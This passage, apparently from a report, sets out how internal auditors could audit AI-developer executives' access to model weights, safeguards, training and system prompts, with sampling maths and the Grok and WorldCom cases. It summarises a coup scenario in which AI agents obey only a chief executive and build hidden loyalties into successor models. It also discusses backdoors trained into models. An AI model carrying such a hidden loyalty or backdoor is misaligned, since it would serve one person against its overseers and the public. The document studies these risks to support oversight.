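An audit of leaders' use of AI needs to cover governance, systems and the models themselves. A governance audit might find a policy that bars executives from exporting model weights, while a system audit finds that the chief executive's account still has permission to do so. Neither would reveal a hidden instruction that someone had trained into a model, so the audit plan also needs to include model audits.

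Gomez and colleagues include insiders among the risks. Their sample risk register scores internal misuse of an unreleased model at 8, and scores both theft of the weights by a foreign state and a catastrophic cyberattack by outside users at 15. The scores are only illustrations, and the register doesn't separate misuse by a junior engineer from misuse by a founder. In the worked example above, a score of 8 would mean an audit every two years. Their sample audit plan covers only the cyberattack risk, with three audits that take 280 days in total, more than one auditor's working year.

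### How often to look

Gomez and colleagues treat yearly audits as the professional baseline, best suited to governance and to systems that change slowly. They would move to half-yearly or quarterly audits after a serious incident, or where the risk is highest. Ad hoc reviews, which take six to eight weeks, would handle unexpected problems. In continuous auditing, software checks records as they come in. This method is the fastest and disturbs staff least, but it needs constant engineering work, and somebody has to check the software.

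They weigh these options mainly by how fast AI changes and how much disruption staff can bear. When auditing leaders, predictability also matters. Senior managers comment on the audit plan, so they know roughly when each audit will happen, and a leader could behave well just for that month. The auditors should therefore reserve some time for unannounced reviews.

Old records may also be gone by the time auditors arrive. Gomez and colleagues wrote a sample audit finding in which routine deletion had removed key data before anyone investigated an incident. If a developer keeps its access logs for 90 days, auditors who come once a year can review only about a quarter of the year. Continuous auditing would solve this for the few events that matter most, such as someone copying the weights or changing the logging itself. The alerts would have to go straight to the auditors, since the engineers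 who maintain the software probably work for management.

### Turning power grabs into audit questions

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. It counts the heads of AI developers among the most likely to try, along with heads of state and military officials. In one of its scenarios, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that obey only the chief executive. These systems build a hidden loyalty to the chief executive into the next generation of models, which passes it on to the one after. Eventually the armed forces buy a model with this loyalty.

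The scenario depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical effort. They expected this to become easier as AI took over the research. If they are right, developers are gradually losing an unplanned safeguard, which is that human colleagues might object.

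The coup scenarios are useful even to a board that thinks a coup is unlikely. The early steps, such as unmonitored access or a hidden instruction, would be executive misuse even if the leader only wanted an advantage over a business rival. Davidson and colleagues argue that many leaders would be opportunists, who would consider seizing power only if they had an easy chance. If they are right, modest safeguards could prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could dismantle them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers log and review internal use of AI, and that security be strong enough to withstand senior executives.

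Auditors can't test for an intention to seize power, but they can look for the steps it would require.

| What a leader might do | What auditors could ask | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Demand unmonitored access to the strongest models, citing productivity or legal liability | Which accounts can use a model without logging or safeguards, and who approved each exception? | System |
| Have staff build a secret loyalty into a model | Can the company trace each change in training to the person who requested it and to an independent reviewer? | System and model |
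| Have AI systems do the same work | Which changes did AI systems make, on whose instructions, and which humans reviewed them? | System and model |
| Replace staff with AI agents that obey one person | What do the agents' rules tell them to do when an executive's order breaks the law or company policy, and do they do it? | Governance and model |
| Divert computing power to a private project | Does each project's actual use match what the company approved? | System |
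| Conceal how capable a model is | Do the test results that directors saw match the original ones? | Governance and model |
| Use a model to get round the company's security | Who reviews the logs of leaders' own use, and can a leader remove entries? | System |

Auditors can answer most of these questions from the company's records. The exception is whether a model has secret loyalties. Auditors can establish that every recorded change went through review, but Davidson and colleagues warn that a sophisticated loyalty could be extremely hard to detect in the model itself. A careful audit report would therefore say that the records were in order without claiming that the model has no secret loyalties.

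Outside evaluators are unlikely to fill the gap soon. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside evaluations still largely ignored how developers use their own models before release.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, had a small-scale case in 2025. In the early hours of 14 May, its chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that someone had circumvented its review process for such changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, as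 SpaceDaily reported.

xAI did not name the person who made the change. Its statement also left out what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. On that occasion an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, publicly blamed an unnamed employee who had come from OpenAI. The employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI did not publicly hold any executive responsible for either change.

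Both changes involved subjects that mattered to Musk, who was xAI's chief executive. SpaceDaily reported that he had previously accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". This doesn't show that he requested the May change, since an employee might have made it to please or embarrass him. Grok generated a reply to one user stating that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject, but a chatbot's output is poor evidence of its instructions.

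An internal auditor could have looked for better evidence, starting with the log of the change and the messages that preceded it. The log would normally show which account made the edit, but the auditor would also need to find out who asked for it. xAI's own investigation may have established who asked for it, but the public has only the company's statement that the change was unauthorised.

Whether a change is unauthorised also depends on who can authorise it. If a chief executive can approve a prompt change on the spot, the same edit counts as authorised. In July 2025, two months after xAI promised tighter review, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and xAI removed an instruction from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that changes to Grok appeared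 to have encouraged the toxic output. Auditors should therefore examine approved changes as well as unapproved ones, and check who gave the approval.

### Whose access, and which powers

The plan should define the group that the auditors will examine, or its members will argue about it later. A reasonable definition would include:

- the founders, whether or not they still hold a post
- the chief executive and the executives who report directly to them
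- assistants, chiefs of staff and advisers who can use a leader's accounts or speak for a leader
- staff of a leader's other companies who have access to the developer's systems
- AI agents that use a leader's credentials or act on a leader's authority
- any other employee, while carrying out a leader's request to use one of the powers described below.

The last group matters most because a chief executive with no technical permissions could still obtain the weights by asking an engineer. An audit limited to leaders' own accounts would miss this.

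If an AI agent works under the chief executive's login, auditors can't tell from the log whether the agent or the chief executive copied a file. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to the person who set it up. That person should answer for what the agent does, much as they would for a human assistant. Otherwise, a leader could blame the software for anything the auditors found.

The audit should cover the powers needed for the four forms of executive misuse, which involve safeguards, model weights, training or instructions, and computing power. It should also cover the powers to turn off logging, alter or delete logs, grant permissions, and approve exceptions to the rules, because these could be used to hide or excuse such misuse.

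Ordinary use falls outside these powers. A chief executive who asks the company's chatbot to improve a speech is doing something any customer could do, and auditors have no reason to read the conversation. Excluding ordinary use keeps the audit small and answers the reasonable objection that executives discuss legal advice, personnel matters and their private lives with these systems.

### The precedent of expense claims

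Auditors have examined executives' expenses for decades, although the sums are usually trivial for the company. They do it because executives often have their claims approved by people who work for them. A typical audit compares the claims with receipts and company policy, checks who approved them, and reports the results to the audit committee. Executives may find this tedious, but few take it as an accusation, since the audits are routine and cover all of them.

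Leaders' use of AI could have the same fixed place in the audit plan, whatever its risk rating. Just as a subordinate shouldn't approve the chief executive's hotel bill, a subordinate shouldn't be the only person to approve the chief executive's request for a copy of the model's weights.

Leaders' use of AI is harder to audit than their expenses. A hotel keeps its own record of a stay, whereas the only record of a leader's session with an internal model may be on the developer's servers. An executive can repay the cost of a private dinner, but nobody can be sure of getting back every copy of a set of weights. Auditors therefore need immediate alerts for weights and logs in addition to the yearly review that is enough for expenses.

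Auditing leaders' use of AI would take up little of the plan. The longest audits in Gomez and colleagues' sample plan take 100 days each, which would be about 5% of an eight-person team's annual working time before subtracting holidays and training. The audit committee could reduce the time spent on this work after a few uneventful years, but executives should have no say in that decision.

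## Testing leaders' access to models and weights

An audit of leaders' access checks whether what they can do with the company's models, and what they have done, was properly approved. Auditors already do this for payroll systems and customer databases, and most of the same methods apply. The main difference is that the people who would normally supply the evidence work for the leaders being audited.

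The profession's guidance on insider threats tends to treat leaders as allies. The IIA's *Auditing Insider Threat Programs* (2018) makes gaining senior management's endorsement the first step in building a programme. Its examples of jobs that need a risk profile are system administrators, help-desk operators and service providers. A new edition replaced it in February 2026, the same month that the IIA's *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* (2025) took effect. The *Requirement* sets minimum requirements for cybersecurity audits. Auditors who leave one out must document their reason, and quality assessors will check whether they conformed. A board can therefore ask to see the reason for any omission.

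An audit of leaders and their delegates, as the audit plan defines them, would have six steps:

1. Obtain a full list of accounts and permissions from a source that leaders don't control.
2. Compare the permissions with approved need.
3. Confirm that the logs are complete and that the people they record can't alter them.
4. Review the use of models without safeguards, exports of weights, emergency access, and changes to training or instructions.
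5. Match recorded computing jobs against metered computing power.
6. Follow every exception to a named approver.

### Listing accounts and permissions

The auditors first need to know where the weights are. A developer may keep copies of a model on its training cluster, on the servers that handle customer requests and in backups, so a list of who can open one storage folder would miss people with access to the other copies. The IIA's *Auditing Computing Infrastructure and IT Operations*, a 2025 guide, discusses a similar problem with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that staff can copy as easily as files. It recommends three controls that would also suit model weights: requiring approval before anyone makes a copy, separating the approvers from the people able to make copies, and having a way to detect unapproved copies.

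For each location, the auditors then list every account with privileged access. The IIA suggests using system-generated lists. When the subjects are leaders, the auditors should run the export themselves or watch someone run it, because a spreadsheet sent by email may be missing rows. In *Finding the Dirt in the Windows Control Environment*, Kha (2016) asks whether the data reviewers receive represents the company's systems. He warns that a list of accounts from the central directory leaves much unexamined, and adds that the rest is easy to extract with ordinary administration tools.

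Some people can't open the weights but could quickly give themselves or someone else access. As the IIA explains, administrators of the account directory can create accounts, reset passwords and change who belongs to which group. Whoever controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, may control every machine on it. The list therefore has to show who can grant access as well as who has it.

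A list of current permissions also misses temporary ones that have expired. ISACA, an international association of IT auditors and security specialists, advises reviewers to collect all changes since the last review along with the current list. If a chief of staff had permission to export weights for two days in March, only the record of changes would show it.

Each account must also be traceable to a person. The auditors can compare the list with staff and contractor records, and treat any account without an owner as an exception. The *Privileged Identity Playbook*, a guide for US federal agencies, describes managing privileged users as distinct identities. Under this approach, a founder would have one account for email and another for privileged work. The auditors could then examine the privileged account closely without reviewing the email account.

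### Comparing permissions with need

For ordinary staff, ISACA recommends comparing each person's access with company policy and their job, asking department heads to confirm that the access is needed, and asking for a justification of any questionable access. Reviewers also look for people who can both request and approve the same action.

Asking department heads whether an executive's access is appropriate works badly, because they would be vouching for their own boss. The audit committee should set the standard beforehand in a written rule. For example, no executive would have permanent permission to export weights, and one who needed it for a particular task would get it for a fixed period.

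*Effective Interactive Privileged Access Review* (Ramaseshan, 2018), an article in ISACA's journal, says that companies should grant privileged access only for a demonstrated business need, with advance approval from the data's owner or an authorised delegate. At an AI developer, the official owner of the weights may be the chief executive or one of the chief executive's subordinates. In that case, the audit committee would have to name a different approver for leaders' requests.

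The audit will most likely find unnecessary access that has an innocent explanation. For example, a founder who wrote the company's first training code may still have the permissions that came with that job. In 2018, the IIA warned about employees who keep unnecessary access after changing jobs, and described a company that reviews access at least every six months and whenever someone changes roles. Removing old permissions also protects the founder, because someone who stole their password could do less with it.

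### Checking the logs

If leaders or their subordinates can edit the logs, clean logs are weak evidence that no one misused their access. The auditors should list everyone who can alter or delete entries, switch off logging, or shorten how long the company keeps records. The IIA recommends controls that prevent anyone from changing or deleting logs of privileged activity. Ramaseshan would make logs read-only, archive them, and store important ones at a backup location.

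Engineers still need some control over the logging system to keep it running. The developer can deal with this by sending a second copy of each entry, as it occurs, to storage that only the auditors or an outside custodian can administer, and the auditors would work from that copy. In Ramaseshan's procedure, the server team supplies the log, a colleague sorts it, a team lead reviews it and a supervisor approves the review. This is reasonable for auditing support engineers, but in an audit of leaders all of those people would answer to the leaders.

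A hash chain shows whether anyone changed a log after the system wrote it. The system calculates a short code, or hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters or removes an entry, the hashes that follow no longer match. The auditors store each day's last hash separately and recalculate the chain during the audit. The chain can't reveal an event that the system never recorded.

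The auditors can test whether the log is complete by performing harmless actions and checking that each one appears with the right name and time. They might open a dummy file stored in the same way as the weights, run a test model without safeguards, and change a permission on a test account. They need to repeat the test on each system, since logging can work on one server and fail on another.

Auditors can also compare the log with records kept for other purposes. A network meter measures how much data leaves a storage system, and a cloud provider bills for some transfers. If the meter shows an outflow as large as a model on a day when the log has no export, the auditors need to find out why, though the cause may be a routine backup.

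### Reviewing what leaders did

Ramaseshan splits the log of privileged access into lines that each show one command, who checked out the account's credentials and when, and the number of the ticket that justified the access. A reviewer can compare the command with the ticket. To save time, he focuses on commands that copy, edit or delete data, and treats viewing as low-risk if the person was authorised.

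This shortcut needs changing for AI models. Running a model without its safeguards is one of the main forms of executive misuse, but it would probably count as viewing because the person doesn't copy, edit or delete anything. The auditors should review these sessions as closely as exports.

| What the auditors review | Main records | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models without safeguards | Session logs and the list of exempt accounts | Does each session fit an approved project? Did the exemption end with the project? |
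| Exports of weights | Storage logs, network records and approvals | Did the right people approve the export beforehand? Is the copy where the approval says, or has someone deleted it? |
| Emergency access | Incident records and session logs | What was the emergency? Did the access end with it? Did an independent person review every action? |
| Changes to training | Version history of code, data and settings | Who requested each change, and did someone independent of them review it? |
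| Changes to standing instructions | Version history and the live text | Does the live text match the approved version? Who asked for the change? |

Emergency access is necessary because systems sometimes fail at night, when the usual approvers are asleep. In 2018 the IIA described a suitable emergency process, which gives a person one-time access and records everything they do. Such cases should be few enough for the auditors to read them all. The IIA also advised companies to alert business owners, data owners and security staff immediately if someone creates an account with the widest powers without the normal approval.

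To check a model's training, Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors read the version history for undocumented changes that could introduce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Auditors would also trace worrying outputs back to the data that may have caused them. The IIA also considers it particularly important to monitor changes to data used in AI, since someone could manipulate the data to bias the results.

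Gomez and colleagues also propose checking that the model the company released is the one that passed its safety tests. The auditors calculate a hash of each set of weights, and a difference in a single number would produce a different hash. This takes little compute and doesn't require them to understand the model. The hashes may differ for innocent reasons, such as a developer compressing the model before release, so the company needs a record of each conversion. The check can't detect a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model before the tests.

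Behavioural warning signs are less useful for detecting misuse by leaders. The IIA's 2018 list includes working at odd hours without authorisation, using removable drives, and asking for access the company has previously denied. Chief executives travel and work at all hours, so the first sign would produce constant false alarms. Software that learns each person's normal behaviour would also treat a leader's long-standing misuse as normal.

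### How many sessions to examine

Auditors often test a random sample of transactions because examining every one would take too long. This method works poorly for checking leaders' access to models and weights. Suppose leaders and their delegates have 1,200 privileged sessions in a quarter, 6 of them improper, and the auditors pick 60 at random. Even if the auditors recognise every improper session they see, there is about a 73% chance that their sample contains none.

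The sample leaves out 1,140 sessions, and it finds nothing only if all six improper sessions are among them. The chance of that is 1,140/1,200 for the first, then 1,139/1,199 for the second, and so on. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1,140/1,200 × 1,139/1,199 × 1,138/1,198 × 1,137/1,197 × 1,136/1,196 × 1,135/1,195) ≈ 0.265

The auditors would find at least one improper session only about 26% of the time. If they sample n of N sessions, and K of the N are improper, the chance of finding at least one is approximately 1 − (1 − n/N)^K. To have a 95% chance, they would need to sample about 470 sessions, nearly two-fifths of the total.

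| Sessions examined | Chance of finding at least one, if 6 are improper | Chance of finding it, if only 1 is improper |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26.5% | 5.0% |
| 120 | 46.9% | 10.0% |
| 300 | 82.3% | 25.0% |
| 471 | 95.0% | 39.3% |
| 1,200 | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most for weights, because a leader needs to copy them only once. To have a 95% chance of finding a single improper session, the auditors would have to examine 1,140 of the 1,200 sessions, so they might as well examine them all. Sampling works better for supplier payments, where an error rate of 0.5% may be tolerable and the auditors mainly want to estimate that rate.

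Examining every session also makes up for imperfect auditors. If they recognise an improper session only half the time, and each attempt is independent, they still have a 98% chance of spotting at least one of the six when they examine all 1,200 sessions. With a sample of 60, their chance falls to about 14%.

Reading 1,200 sessions at ten minutes each would take 200 hours. Software can reduce this by matching sessions to approvals. If it matched 1,100 of them, auditors could read the remaining 100 closely and check a random sample of the matched ones to see whether the approvals describe what happened. A random sample can miss sessions that matter, so the auditors should still read every session that involved an export of weights or a change to the logs.

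Auditors can't find an unlogged session by reading the log, whether they sample it or review every entry. If the six improper sessions went unrecorded, the auditors could read all 1,194 others and correctly conclude that each was proper. Only the completeness tests and the comparisons with outside records could reveal the gap, so the auditors should test the logs before they spend weeks reading them.

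### Matching jobs to computing power

The auditors can check computing use separately, because even unrecorded jobs use chip time and electricity. They compare the total from a meter, such as the chips' own usage counters or a cloud provider's bill, with the total for recorded jobs that belong to approved projects. Both totals are usually measured in accelerator-hours, where one accelerator-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

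Suppose, in another hypothetical case, that a developer's meters show 2,000,000 accelerator-hours for a quarter and that recorded jobs account for 1,994,000. The remaining 6,000 hours are enough to run 250 accelerators for a full day. But they are only 0.3% of the total, so an auditor who tolerates differences of up to 0.5%, or 10,000 hours, would not question them.

A percentage also becomes more lenient as the company grows. At a developer ten times as large, 0.5% would be 100,000 hours, or more than 4,000 chips for a day. It would be better to set the tolerance in hours, based on the smallest unapproved job the board would want to know about.

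The auditors should then sort the unexplained hours by date and location. If 6,000 hours were spread evenly over the quarter, they would equal fewer than three chips running at any moment, which crashed jobs and maintenance could easily explain. If all the hours fell on one day in one data centre, someone probably used the chips to run something.

This check works best for detecting diverted computing power. Copying weights uses almost no computing power, and a leader's conversations with a model could use too little to stand out from ordinary variation. An unapproved job could also be recorded under an approved project's name, so that its hours appear to be explained. The auditors should therefore select the largest jobs that leaders or their delegates requested and ask the project's own staff what each one produced.

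### Following exceptions to a name

An exception is anything the auditors can't match to a valid approval. For each one, they need the name of the individual who approved it (not "the executive office" or a shared mailbox), the date, and the rule that gave that person the authority. A session approved only after it took place is still an exception, although there may be a harmless reason for the late approval.

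The account holder may also have been acting for someone else. If an engineer exported weights because the chief executive's assistant asked, the auditors should record the names of the engineer, the assistant and the chief executive. ISACA advises reviewers to keep detailed records of every response and justification, which would help if someone later changed their explanation.

Most exceptions will probably come from poor record-keeping, such as an expired ticket or an approval given by phone. In Ramaseshan's procedure, a supervisor uses their own judgement about an exception and consults the security compliance team. When an exception involves a leader, nobody who works for that leader should make the decision, so the auditors take unexplained exceptions to the audit committee.

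### Whether auditors have the skills

The IIA said in 2018 that every auditor needs some knowledge of the main IT risks but that only specialists need deep expertise. A chief audit executive whose team lacks the necessary skills must obtain competent help, and the IIA suggested outside specialists or the company's own IT staff. IT staff can explain how a system works, but when auditing leaders, auditors should check those explanations against original records.

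Much of the work needs less knowledge of AI than it may seem, because listing permissions, testing logs and comparing hashes are ordinary IT audit tasks. Judging whether a change to training data was suspicious is harder, and a developer might need an outside researcher for a few weeks a year to help with it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* advertisement calls for at least 12 to 15 years' relevant experience and lists professional certificates as welcome but optional. Putting experience ahead of certificates seems sensible for this kind of audit.

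OpenAI also wants its auditors to use AI to find anomalies and control weaknesses. AI could make it affordable to read all 1,200 sessions. But if the auditors use the developer's own model, the leaders under examination may be able to change it. The auditors could instead use a fixed copy whose hash they have recorded, or another company's open-weight model running on machines they control. They should also add some invented improper sessions to the data to see whether the model flags them.

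### Limiting what the auditors can reach

An auditor with access to everything would be an attractive target for spies and thieves, and could become an insider threat too. Gomez and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the danger:

- **Tiered access.** General auditors can read policies and staff and finance records through ordinary company systems. Only technical specialists can examine weights, security investigations or the results of dangerous-capability tests.
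- **Clean rooms.** The specialists work in a closed environment with no outside network, and can't copy text, attach a drive or capture the screen. For the most sensitive material, they have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters.
- **Time and rate limits.** Access ends on a fixed date, and the auditors can make only a limited number of queries, which makes it hard to extract a lot of material. OpenAI used such limits when it let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inspect the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

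These ideas have precedents outside AI. Companies planning a merger use restricted teams to examine each other's confidential data, and governments use secure rooms for classified documents.

The greatest danger in auditing leaders' access is that the auditors could copy the weights. They can usually do the audit without access to the weights, because they mostly need records about them. A program can calculate a hash inside the secure system and show the auditors only the result. Such records let the auditors confirm that a copy exists and who made it.

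Clean rooms create a problem when auditors are investigating the company's leaders. Gomez and colleagues would log everything evaluators do there, which is a reasonable protection against theft. But if the company's security team reads those logs, it can see whose sessions the auditors are examining, and the chief executive can ask the team for that information. The logs should go to the audit committee's chair or an outside custodian instead. Time limits on access can also obstruct an audit if an executive decides when they expire, so the committee should control extensions.

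A developer may refuse access even with these protections. Gomez and colleagues say auditors should then offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. They warn against relying on policies alone, citing audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

### Privacy and legal privilege

Monitoring employees can break privacy laws, which differ between countries and US states. The IIA therefore recommended in 2018 that companies coordinate monitoring with their legal and human resources departments. Those departments normally answer to the chief executive, so the audit committee should take advice from its own lawyer for an audit of leaders.

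The auditors can also limit what they read by first checking each session's account, time, model and amount of data, and opening its content only if those details don't match an approval. The company should give leaders written notice that it records privileged sessions and that auditors may read them.

A leader who used an internal model to work on legal advice may also object on grounds of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Leaders can't normally invoke the company's privilege against its own audit committee, but they may hold privilege over advice from a personal lawyer.

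A lawyer from outside the audit team can read the disputed text, remove what the auditors shouldn't see and pass on the rest. Privilege generally protects what a client and lawyer tell each other, not the underlying facts. A leader could have a good privilege claim over the wording of a prompt but none over a log entry that records a 500-gigabyte transfer out of the company.

### Telling misuse from research

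Legitimate research can look exactly like misuse. A founder who still does safety research might ask an unrestricted model how to attack a power grid to find out whether it would help, and the transcript alone may not show that purpose.

Auditors can require a leader to register work with models or weights in advance, giving its purpose, a list of models, an end date and a reviewer who doesn't report to the leader. They can then check whether each session fits the registration without having to judge the science. A leader could register a false purpose, but would have to put it in writing and keep the sessions consistent with it.

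Researchers will object to needing a ticket for every new idea. A developer could give them standing approval for exploratory work in an environment that records everything, limits computing power and blocks exports. Copying weights or changing a live model would still need specific approval. Ramaseshan describes a similar compromise for support analysts who ask for unrestricted access to simplify their work. He recommends separating permission to read from permission to edit, delete or run programs, and requiring a specific ticket for riskier commands.

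Some sessions will remain ambiguous. An auditor can report that a session lacked approval without alleging a motive, which is more accurate than calling it misuse. If the same leader has unapproved sessions quarter after quarter, the committee can judge whether the pattern suggests misuse.

### Whether any developer has run such an audit

The job advertisements and the audit committee charter described earlier don't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX has audited its leaders' access to models and weights. The remit in OpenAI's advertisement for a technology auditor comes closest, but it describes future work.

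In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered organisational controls or compliance with their own safety frameworks. Developers mostly obtained security certificates and outside tests of particular models. Internal audit reports are normally confidential, so a developer could have examined its leaders' access without outsiders knowing. A developer could safely publish the date of the audit, the number of leaders covered and whether the auditors had direct access to the logs.

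## Reporting on the chief executive, and how such audits have fared

Suppose the auditors trace an exception and find that an engineer exported a model's weights without a second approval because the chief executive asked. The chief executive may not want the board to know.

### From the log to the audit committee

The auditors should secure the evidence before they ask anyone for an explanation, because people will learn from the first question what the auditors are examining. This means saving the log entries, the approvals and the messages around the export, recording a hash of each file, and suspending any automatic deletion. If the auditors already copy these records every month, another copy will not look unusual.

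The chief audit executive then decides who may know about the discovery. A short written list might contain the auditor who made it, one technical specialist, the audit committee's chair and the committee's lawyer. The IIA normally expects auditors to communicate throughout an audit with the people responsible for the activity, who in this case are the security team and, above them, the chief executive. A separate confidential inquiry on the committee's behalf would therefore be safer.

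The next step is to meet the committee's chair without management present. The IIA's Standards give two routes to the board. When management has accepted more risk than the company tolerates, the chief audit executive must first discuss it with senior management, which would warn the chief executive, and must go to the board if that discussion fails. When a senior manager has breached the company's ethical expectations, the chief audit executive "should" report it to the board. The second route suits this case, but it is optional, because "should" in the Standards marks a preferred practice and only "must" marks a requirement. A developer could make this route compulsory in its audit charter.

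If the concern involves the board's chair, the Standards recommend telling the entire board. At a company like SpaceX, where the chief executive is also the chair, that would include the person under suspicion, so the auditor should go to the independent directors instead.

At the first meeting, the auditor should explain what the records show, what remains unknown, and whether the chief executive's access needs to be blocked immediately. The committee then hires a law firm that does no regular work for management. The lawyers can run the interviews and advise on whether the company must notify the authorities. They should also make sure the chief executive can respond before the committee reaches a conclusion, since there may be an approval the auditors never saw. The chief executive's response can wait until the evidence is safe.

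The final report must state the findings and their significance, explain any limits on the audit's scope, and name the people responsible for fixing the problem. If a finding concerns the chief executive, a director should be responsible for the fix. The Standards allow different versions for different readers, so managers could receive the recommendations on export approvals without the account of who asked for the copy.

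If someone refuses to hand over a log, the auditors should record which log they requested and when, who refused, on whose instructions, and what they can't conclude without it. The chief audit executive must also give the board the facts of any disagreement with management that may affect the auditors' ability to do their work, so that directors can decide whether to intervene. The working papers should let another competent auditor reach the same conclusions, which would help if the chief executive managed to remove the first auditor.

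### If the board accepts the risk

The directors may read the report and do nothing. Under the Standards, the board decides how to deal with a risk that the auditor considers unacceptable, and resolving it isn't the auditor's job. The chief audit executive can still ask for the decision in writing, with the reasons, the date and the names of those who made it. Giving the decision an expiry date would help, because the directors would then have to review it. If they promise action, the auditors should check later whether they took it.

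A board can accept some risks, and could let a founder keep a copy of an old model for research, but it can't authorise the company to break the law, for example by ignoring the safety framework it published under California's SB 53. Auditors who find a legal violation must report it to people or bodies with the authority to act, as laws and company policies specify. But they must not disclose confidential information to unauthorised parties unless a legal or professional duty requires it. In effect, the IIA leaves it to the law to determine when an auditor reports outside the company, and its Standards wouldn't justify sending the finding to a journalist.

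US law rarely obliges a private company's internal auditors to report outside the company, and puts more of that duty on the external auditor. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an accounting firm that finds an illegal act with a material effect on the accounts must take it to the board if management fails to deal with it. If the firm then reports that this failure will affect its audit opinion or make it resign, the board has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the firm must. An internal auditor at a listed developer could therefore take a finding to the external auditor, who has more power to force action. But this route works only for misuse that affects the accounts.

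Internal auditors are often allowed to report to the authorities even when they are not required to. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud and certain other frauds to a federal agency. California law protects employees, including those of private companies, who report suspected legal violations to a government agency. SB 53 adds protections for some staff.

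The SEC also pays rewards to whistleblowers, but its rules generally exclude internal auditors unless they first reported the matter inside the company and waited 120 days. Exceptions include auditors who reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation. The rule limits the reward, not the right to report, so an auditor who fears immediate harm has no legal reason to wait. Such an auditor needs their own lawyer, because the committee's lawyer represents the committee.

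### WorldCom

The best-known case of internal auditors exposing top executives is WorldCom, a US telecommunications company. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) was written by three directors who joined the board after the scandal broke. They counted more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. They found that Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had directed the fraud, and they traced the pressure behind it to Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive.

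Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, reported to Sullivan in most respects. Until early 2002 her team mostly audited operations and left the accounts to the external auditor, Arthur Andersen. WorldCom had 3,111 employees for each internal auditor, compared with 1,639 at other telecommunications companies. The audit committee met for as little as three to five hours a year. Some employees who doubted the accounts avoided the internal auditors because they believed the team worked for Sullivan.

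In late May 2002 Cooper brought forward an audit of capital spending. On 29 May a finance employee attributed a discrepancy between two reports to "prepaid capacity", a term the auditors had apparently never heard. It referred to the cost of carrying calls and data, which WorldCom had been recording as an investment instead of an expense, making its profits look larger. The controller, David Myers, questioned the need for the audit in emails. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone it until the third quarter because management had things to "clean up", but she continued the audit.

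Gene Morse, a manager on Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team, got access to WorldCom's computerised journal system and soon found one of the false entries, which stood out because it was a huge round number. WorldCom staff had repeatedly refused to give Arthur Andersen, the external auditor, access to the general ledger. Interviews were much less useful to the internal auditors, since the first two employees they questioned both knew more than they admitted. Beresford and colleagues also found that Sullivan had given Myers and six other managers $20,000 each of his own money in late 2000. He asked for nothing in return, but such gifts can make people loyal to an executive instead of the company.

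WorldCom's *Sworn Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act* gives the dates of what followed:

- **About 12 June:** Cooper and a colleague, Glyn Smith, contacted Max Bobbitt, the audit committee's chair. He brought in the partner at KPMG, which had replaced Arthur Andersen the month before.
- **About 17 June:** The auditors interviewed Myers, who, according to Beresford and colleagues, admitted that he had no support for the entries.
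- **About 19 June:** Bobbitt and another member contacted the committee's outside lawyers.
- **20 June:** The committee met. Sullivan had asked Bobbitt that morning for a few more days before he informed its members, and Bobbitt had refused.
- **25 June:** The board dismissed Sullivan. WorldCom told the SEC and then the public that it had misclassified about $3.85 billion of costs.

Bobbitt's help was crucial, and the committee moved quickly once it knew, but it handled the evidence less well. The company didn't order staff to preserve documents until 20 June, about eight days after Cooper went to Bobbitt, and it sent the order to Sullivan and the people who reported to him. Sullivan and Myers also attended that day's committee meeting, where some directors found Sullivan's explanation reasonable. He then had until 24 June to defend the entries. The delay did little visible harm because the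 auditors had already found the entries in the ledger. If a leader still had access to model weights, four days could be enough to make and hide another copy.

Cooper's success is limited evidence about auditing a sitting chief executive, because Ebbers had resigned in April, before her team found the entries. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2005. While he was in office, the board had approved more than $400 million in loans and guarantees for him, and directors rarely challenged him. It is hard to know how they would have responded to an audit finding about him a year earlier.

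It is a warning sign when an audit team works for the executive who controls the most important records but spends its time examining something else. WorldCom's auditors examined operations while the fraud was in the accounts. An AI developer's auditors could similarly miss a leader's misuse of the models if they examine the accounts instead.

### Nissan and Toshiba

Japanese police arrested Carlos Ghosn, Nissan's chairman and former chief executive, in November 2018 over allegations that he had under-reported his pay. Nissan also accused him of using company money for private purposes. Ghosn denies wrongdoing. He left Japan in 2019, before his trial.

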